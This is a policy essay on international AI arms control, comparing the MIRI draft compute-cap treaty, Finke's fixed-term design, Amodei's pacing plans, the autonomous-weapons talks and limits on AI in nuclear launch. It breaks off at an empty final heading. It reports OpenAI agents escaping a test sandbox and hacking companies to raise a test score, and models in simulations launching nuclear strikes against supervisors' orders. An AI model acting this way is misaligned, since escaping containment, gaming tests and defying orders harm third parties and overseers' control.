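Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A country that pauses alone therefore gives up its lead and gains the world little time.

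A treaty can end some races more easily than others. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one version, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. Inspections could reassure them both. In another, the leader would pause but the laggard would use the time to overtake, so the laggard has no reason to let inspectors in. According to the article, the laggard in the model stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chips are restricted.

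Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for a time when the US and Chinese governments are both worried enough to sign it, and they accept that neither is at present.

A verified limit also requires something to inspect, and advanced chips could be inspected. Like enriched uranium, they are hard to do without and come from few producers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making their main processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. However, China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

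### The 2025 draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and a commentary that cites precedents for them. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

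Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

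Article III gives control to an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and initially has only two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and reviews training day to day. In an emergency, its director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV limits the compute used for training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

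| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

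The limit is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues compare the low limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its parties scrap warships. But nobody can scrap a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft lets people keep using existing models and restricts only their further training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

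One assumption behind the draft treaty is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could not yet do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, with more invasive inspections. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If governments signed the 2025 text today, they would stop large training runs but leave laboratories with models that can do some of the forbidden research.

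#### Chips and inspections

Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to find and gather its clusters and submit a register of their locations and the type and number of their chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips stay on the register until an inspector has overseen their destruction.

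The number 16 follows from the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore enter the monitored range by accident but would be unlikely to reach the banned level that way. If ten hidden clusters of this size worked together without losing efficiency, they could reach it in about ten weeks, so the draft also forbids owners to network small clusters.

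Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's threshold is far below that, so governments would have to rely on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers, to whom Article X promises asylum.

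Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared site. Members may generally sell chips to one another, but they need the Council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to other members. Otherwise a country could join, build factories and leave.

Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. Possible methods include cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, though many of the more technical ones still need years of development, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

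Article X adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects. The host must open the site within 24 hours and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries best able to break the treaty, could veto inspections on their own territory. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the data that the technical body collects. It also preserves their right to watch each other with satellites and other intelligence. Against a secret American or Chinese project, the treaty would thus work more like SALT I, which relied on such national technical means, than like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

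#### Research

The articles on research are probably the hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues include them because better algorithms weaken the compute ceiling, cutting the training compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. It also bars countries from funding, teaching or publishing work that the technical body prohibits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

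The main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Article IX allows American and Chinese officials to enforce the rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed, using ordinary computers.

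An authoritarian government would also find a register of scientists useful. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, a single company might gain control of superintelligence, which would concentrate power much more than a treaty would. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent something they doubt will happen.

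#### Violations

Under Article XI, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". Under Article XII, these include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Given credible evidence, any party may take these actions against any country, including one that never joined, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

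The consensus rule is a problem here too. Since the United States or China could block a finding against itself, the other would have to decide alone whether to attack. Unlike Iran, both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would accept a strike on its data centres because it had signed Article XII. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would threaten force anyway, and that an explicit article can at least limit when they use it. That may be true for smaller countries, but between the United States and China, the more credible penalty for cheating is that the other country would resume training.

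### How a limit would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. A country may withdraw on the same grounds as under New START if it gives 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. In principle, this would leave it with less AI capacity than the countries that stayed, and it could still face protective actions after withdrawing.

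Finke examined how earlier treaties provide for their own end, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the main nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets a condition that would end the treaty outright once the parties had achieved their aim. Their exit clauses mainly deal with countries that want to leave before then. The lack of an end condition hardly matters for germ warfare, because nobody hopes to resume it later. But many supporters of a limit on AI eventually want the benefits of better models, and governments would be reluctant to sign without knowing what would let them resume development. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, but left them out of the articles.

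Finke would raise the compute ceiling in steps as the world met agreed conditions. It is hard to find conditions that accurately reflect safety and are also easy to check. Everyone can agree on whether a date has passed, but its passing isn't evidence of safety, and developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final year preparing to exceed it. Governments could count AI accidents, but someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause one, and a lack of accidents with restricted models is poor evidence about unrestricted ones. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might still disagree with it, for example about how much weight to give mass unemployment, and resent having to follow its verdict.

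Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, with the limit in force from the start. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke took the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before deciding what to restrict.

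Choosing between these designs largely means choosing who benefits from deadlock. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them, so the more cautious country prevails. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume training could apparently do so by rejecting every condition, waiting five years and refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely, but a treaty could not easily leave the United States or China out of that group.

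The two proposals also differ on notice of withdrawal, for which Finke recommends four months. Finke reasons that if a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, members must be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

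Finke's four-month notice period protects members from an outsider. The MIRI draft sets 12 months to protect them from the country that is leaving, because they need time to remove its chips. Members would have less reason to prefer four months if they could reliably track chips in other countries, and Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI at all.

### Plans that need less agreement

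On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

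A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement whose request Clarke found vague. They wanted tools for use only if a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, although CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gives the impression that they wanted to slow down at once. The request is sensible even from someone who doubts that a slowdown will be needed, because the tools take years to develop. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods. But the letter committed its signatories to very little, and OpenAI could endorse it while expecting the need for pacing only "at some point in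 the future".

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express, the plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would seek to coordinate with other governments, including China's.

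The last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei cites SALT as a model. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. This is a good objection to relying on satellites. Evaluators inside the data centre could learn much more, but China would have to let them in.

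Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, concentrates on legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the proposals: risk assessments before training or internal use, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law banning superintelligence.

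The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also called in November for a global framework on AI within a year. Such a framework could range from shared incident reports to binding limits, but governments would have to agree to any version.

| Proposal | Who could enact it | Is another country's consent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China first, then other countries | Yes |
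| *Pacing the Frontier* | The US government could pay for research on the tools | Not for the research; yes for an international effort |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, or a government by law | No |
| Common limits among companies in democracies | Companies, with government support | Not within one country; yes for companies abroad |
| Amodei's coordination with China | The American, Chinese and allied governments | Yes |
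| Amodei's November legislation | The US Congress | No |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | The US Congress | No, but it would bind only those under American law |
| Guterres's global framework | UN member states | Yes |

An American law could accomplish a good deal while American companies lead. But if Chinese developers kept their pace, a 90-day wait would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead, and three waits would use up all of it. Congress could therefore enact the first wait without China's consent, but repeated waits would bring back the problem that no country can slow down alone for long.

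How much time is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt of decades, because they doubt anyone knows how to align a superintelligence and think even five years might be too short. Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a halt of decades might postpone many such cures, although the MIRI draft would allow AI designed specifically for medicine.

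### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works, defends the comparison against critics who say the technologies are too different. Hatz argues that writers can learn from nuclear policy even where AI policy cannot copy it. They can borrow its concepts, learn from its failures and, encouraged by its more ambitious proposals, think on the same scale. The defence is fair, but the sample favours it. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether it leads to good policy.

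The nuclear comparison is a useful guide to bargaining. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb.

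On this reading, the MIRI draft is right to give China an equal vote, though it asks all other countries to accept limits they had no vote on. Amodei's September plan is more open to the Soviet objection, since it would restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

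The nuclear analogy also helps in designing a limit when it draws attention to a scarce input, but treating chips like uranium is misleading. Chips give off no radiation that would help an inspector find them. A government that gives up its uranium or plutonium also gives up the bomb, because the bomb contains the material, whereas a trained model does not contain the chips used to train it. Hatz notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors who found an illegal data centre a month after training ended might be too late to stop the weights from spreading.

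Nuclear history may also give a false idea of how governments come to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Baruch Plan failed even though everyone had seen what the atomic bomb could do. AI has had no comparable event. OpenAI's escaped agents alarmed many people in the industry, but President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay.

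## The case for banning particular weapons and uses

Supporters of narrower bans ask much less of governments than MIRI does. They would forbid certain weapons and acts, chiefly letting a machine choose which people to kill or when to launch a nuclear missile, but would not restrict chips, data centres or general-purpose models. A government could accept such a ban without believing that superintelligence is near or opening its data centres to a rival, though the ban would not affect most military AI.

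### Which limits states keep

Lamberth and Scharre studied past attempts to limit weapons, from papal bans on the crossbow to New START, and concluded that success depends on how much states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

A government judges whether arms control is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against what Lamberth and Scharre call its "horribleness", which includes cruelty to soldiers, indiscriminate harm to civilians and danger to political stability. States have outlawed poison gas but failed to abolish nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to the governments that own them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This makes it harder for campaigners to ban the autonomous weapons that concern them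 most, since those may also be the ones armies value most.

A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, if armies can keep to it, if each side can check that the others comply, and if few countries have to agree. Even armies that intend to keep to a limit can break it by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could break an agreement in the same way.

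A ban on all military AI meets few of the conditions for a successful ban. Armies expect AI to change warfare and do not want to give it up. The technology is so widespread that a great many countries would have to agree. The ban would also be less clear than "no gas", a rule soldiers understand, because governments do not agree on where ordinary software ends and AI begins.

Lamberth and Scharre think narrow bans have a better chance, and their evidence is the diplomacy of the industrial age. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new weapons. They made rules for poison gas, submarines and aircraft, but never tried to keep chemistry or the internal combustion engine out of other countries' hands. Many of these rules failed because diplomats had guessed wrongly about how armies and navies would use the weapons, not because the weapons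 were hard to define. A submarine was supposed to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship, which left it exposed to even lightly armed merchant ships. An early ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could open canisters of chlorine at Ypres in 1915 without technically breaking it.

Negotiators can avoid some of this by basing a rule on a weapon's purpose. The later ban on blinding lasers, for example, applies to lasers designed to blind people, whatever their power. Armies also give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it, and for autonomous weapons that time is running out. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already here and spreading fast. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations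 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), is more cautious. It cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets on their own are already present in some conflict zones, but adds that there has been no widespread rollout.

### Prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate the rest

Someone who uses an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explains that the operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about targets. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, because a sensor and a simple rule can be enough.

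The proposal with the most support has two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people directly. They would restrict the development and use of all others. Cordula Droege of the ICRC stressed that the aim is to set red lines, not to ban every autonomous weapon, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. A ship could presumably keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, subject to the treaty's restrictions. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 referred to the same "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants something similar, but would prohibit weapons that humans cannot "meaningfully" control, rather than those with unpredictable effects, as the ICRC proposes.

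By Lamberth and Scharre's tests, the ban on targeting people is the strongest part. It is fairly clear, since designers must decide whether a weapon will look for people, but some cases would still be awkward. A drone that hunts tanks kills their crews, and the ICRC's wording would seem to allow it because the drone does not target the crews *directly*. A drone that hunts motorcycles would also pass, although there is little reason to target a motorcycle except to hit its rider.

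The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because predictability is a matter of degree and no army is likely to describe its own weapon as unpredictable. The second tier may be weaker still, because it would consist of rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Lamberth and Scharre found that in wartime, armies have generally kept complete bans better than rules of that kind.

Opponents of a new treaty reply that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapons they use. This is a reasonable answer for unpredictable weapons, since a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can hardly take the precautions the law already requires. It does not address the case for banning weapons that target people. The laws of war let soldiers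 kill enemy soldiers, so a machine that did so accurately could well be legal today, and only a new rule would forbid it.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that the weapons it would ban have military value. War planners hope that autonomous weapons will keep their own soldiers out of danger and decide faster than people can, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a weapon that picks its own targets can look just like one that does not. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that countries worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban *all* small armed drones, autonomous or not, since anyone can see a drone's size. That ban would be easier to verify but much less desirable, because armies that rely on small piloted drones would lose those too.

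### Thirteen years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. But any protocol they adopt has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers.

At their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. By the next review conference, in December 2021, a majority of the parties wanted curbs on autonomous weapons for the first time. The United States and Russia, which were developing such weapons, opposed them, and the conference ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures. The ICRC (2021) called the decisions missed opportunities.

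In 2023 the parties gave the group a narrower task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). These elements are the building blocks of a possible agreement. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising, and support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on it (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). During one week of talks in March 2026, the number rose from just over 40 to more than 70 after a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

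On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had nevertheless adopted its report by consensus that day. But the elements left open the hardest question, which was whether the resulting instrument would be legally binding.

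Supporters also used the UN General Assembly, where resolutions of this kind need only a majority but are not binding. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 voted against and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

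The number of supporters had hardly changed in two years, but they were asking for more. In 2025 they had wanted the experts to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. But voting in New York is an easy way to show support. Three weeks later, when the parties in Geneva had to decide whether to start negotiations, only around 100 countries pressed for binding rules.

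### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, who had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, asked delegates in a video message to move toward negotiating a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed a timetable for negotiations, and Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower one. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to finish negotiating within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

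The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but delegates argued overnight over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The table compares what they adopted with the two timetables.

| | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate and submit a draft protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Protocol |
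| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol | 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 | Protocol |
| Adopted on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument | 2027 and 2028 | Open; the experts are to recommend one in 2028 |

The conference thus kept Schialer's two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Agreeing to negotiate a protocol more or less concedes that there should be one, but a government can help "elaborate" an instrument for two years and still insist that it remain voluntary. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement word as "develop". RTS broadcasts in French, where *élaborer* can mean either, so both versions probably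 refer to the same word.

Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of adopting binding rules soon. Russia obstructed the talks most. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and procedural disputes also kept the review conference from its purpose of reviewing how well the parties were carrying out the existing convention. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though people often cite Ukraine's defence as a reason not to restrict such weapons. However, many of the discussions excluded observers, so much of the public information about the bargaining comes from diplomats and campaigners on one side of it.

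Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", Anews reported. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

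Tegmark slightly understates the mandate. The experts already have an agreed set of elements and must now say what legal form the instrument should take, which earlier mandates let them avoid. But the consensus rule still applies, so the countries that removed "negotiate" in 2026 can also block a protocol in 2028.

#### Does it matter whether the rules are binding?

Lamberth and Scharre found that legal status made little difference to whether states kept an agreement. Governments broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding understanding among exporters, has had some success. Reciprocity, the fear that an enemy would answer a violation in kind, mattered more. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. On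 this evidence, a voluntary code observed by both Russia and the United States would protect more people than a treaty neither had joined.

The opponents' behaviour suggests that a binding text constrains states more than a voluntary one, since otherwise they would have had little reason to fight over it until four in the morning. Morrow's findings may help to explain American reluctance, because domestic institutions can make a democracy keep a treaty for a while after its enemy has stopped. A US government that expected Russia to cheat might therefore prefer a voluntary code, which it could abandon as quickly as Russia did.

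Supporters could also negotiate in a forum that doesn't require consensus. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a place to start negotiations if the convention failed, and campaigners had already won bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the convention. A majority could agree on a strong text, but the countries that opposed it in Geneva would presumably not join. Such a treaty would be of limited use to Ukraine, because it would bind Ukraine but not its enemy.

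### Human control of nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest of the narrow bans, because only nine countries have such weapons and presumably few leaders want a machine to take this decision from them. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to an official account of their meeting. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, quotes the account in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. In reports for a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia called the decisive role of human judgment an "immutable constant".

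A later government can change these policy statements without breaking any agreement. A first draft of the American declaration on responsible military AI, in 2023, included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version omitted it. Kimball therefore wants the nuclear-armed states to make a joint commitment, and repeated the call two months later. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that this should ideally be a binding agreement. The laureates at Castel Gandolfo also wanted a treaty, though their wording would forbid only "reckless" integration of AI.

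Nuclear powers have announced principles much more readily than they have accepted obligations. In December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Yet Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in every action critical to a nuclear decision. They may have opposed the resolution partly because it covered whole systems, including how they gather and pass on information, and linked its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

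Rivals could not easily see whether a country was keeping a promise not to automate its nuclear launch decision. Lamberth and Scharre give AI in nuclear command as an example of a use that an adversary probably could not observe. Verification may matter less here than for other limits, because a government that secretly automated its launch decision would gain some speed but risk a nuclear war by mistake. Most governments therefore already have a strong reason not to cheat.

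The larger difficulty is that the promise covers only the final decision. Software could still filter the warning data, estimate whether an attack was real and give the president a short list of responses. The commander of American nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already integral to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment, which researchers call automation bias, and a leader facing a reported missile attack would have only minutes to question that advice.

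Experiments with language models give some reason to worry about AI advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Both studies used models that are now old, and playing a leader in a simulation differs from analysing radar data. The results support a ban on automated launch more directly than a ban on using AI for advice.

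Kimball would also restrict AI beyond the launch decision. Programs that help with early warning would have no physical connection to the systems used to authorize a launch, and nobody would use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. Nuclear-armed states would also regularly tell a group of experts about the AI in their command systems. An inspector could check the physical separation, but it is hard to imagine the United States or Russia showing a rival how its launch network fits together. At first, then, an agreement would probably have to rely on what governments chose to report.

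### Software that only recommends targets

In conventional war, the main objection to narrow bans is that they leave the same gap. A ban on autonomous weapons does not apply when a machine finds the target, ranks it and suggests a weapon, and an officer then clicks "approve".

Such a ban would not have covered Maven, the best-documented case from 2026, because people choose the targets and order the strikes, according to CSIS. Maven still shows that AI can transform the pace of a war without autonomous weapons. The case does not prove that the human role was a formality, because the public record does not show how often people rejected the software's proposals in Iran.

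Human approval may not be much of a safeguard. Suppose a program proposes 500 targets in a day and is wrong about 5% of them. An officer who spent one minute on each target would need more than eight hours to review the list, and would have to find the 25 mistakes using much the same data that led to them. An army could employ more officers, but it would then lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

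Supporters of a ban could respond by defining human control strictly, so that a person who approves targets in bulk does not count as exercising it. Stop Killer Robots leans toward this definition when it refers to *meaningful* control. A strict definition would also prevent a government from evading the ban by adding a button to an autonomous weapon and having someone press it. However, it would bring systems like Maven into the negotiations, and the United States is even less likely to give those up. By Lamberth and Scharre's first test, a narrow ban has a chance partly because it leaves out what the strongest armies value most.

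States could also deal with targeting software separately. On the same day as the nuclear resolution, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. Kimball judged the exchanges inconclusive. International summits on responsible military AI, most recently in A Coruña in 2026, have addressed similar issues, but without much support from the United States, Russia or China. A separate process would not delay the ban on autonomous weapons, but so far these efforts have produced less than the Geneva talks on those weapons.

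Anthropic took the narrow position in its contract dispute with the Pentagon, objecting to fully autonomous weapons but not to its model's use in Maven. A supplier can enforce such a limit without inspectors by refusing to sell, but only for its own product.

The Pentagon's demand is that contracts allow "any lawful use", so as long as no law forbids autonomous weapons that target people, a supplier that wants to exclude them has to argue for its own exception. If the United States joined a treaty banning these weapons, using a model in one would become unlawful, and contracts with the Pentagon's wording would no longer permit it. No company would have to renegotiate. Using a model to pick targets for an officer to approve would remain lawful, so the same contracts would still allow it.

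## The case against AI arms control

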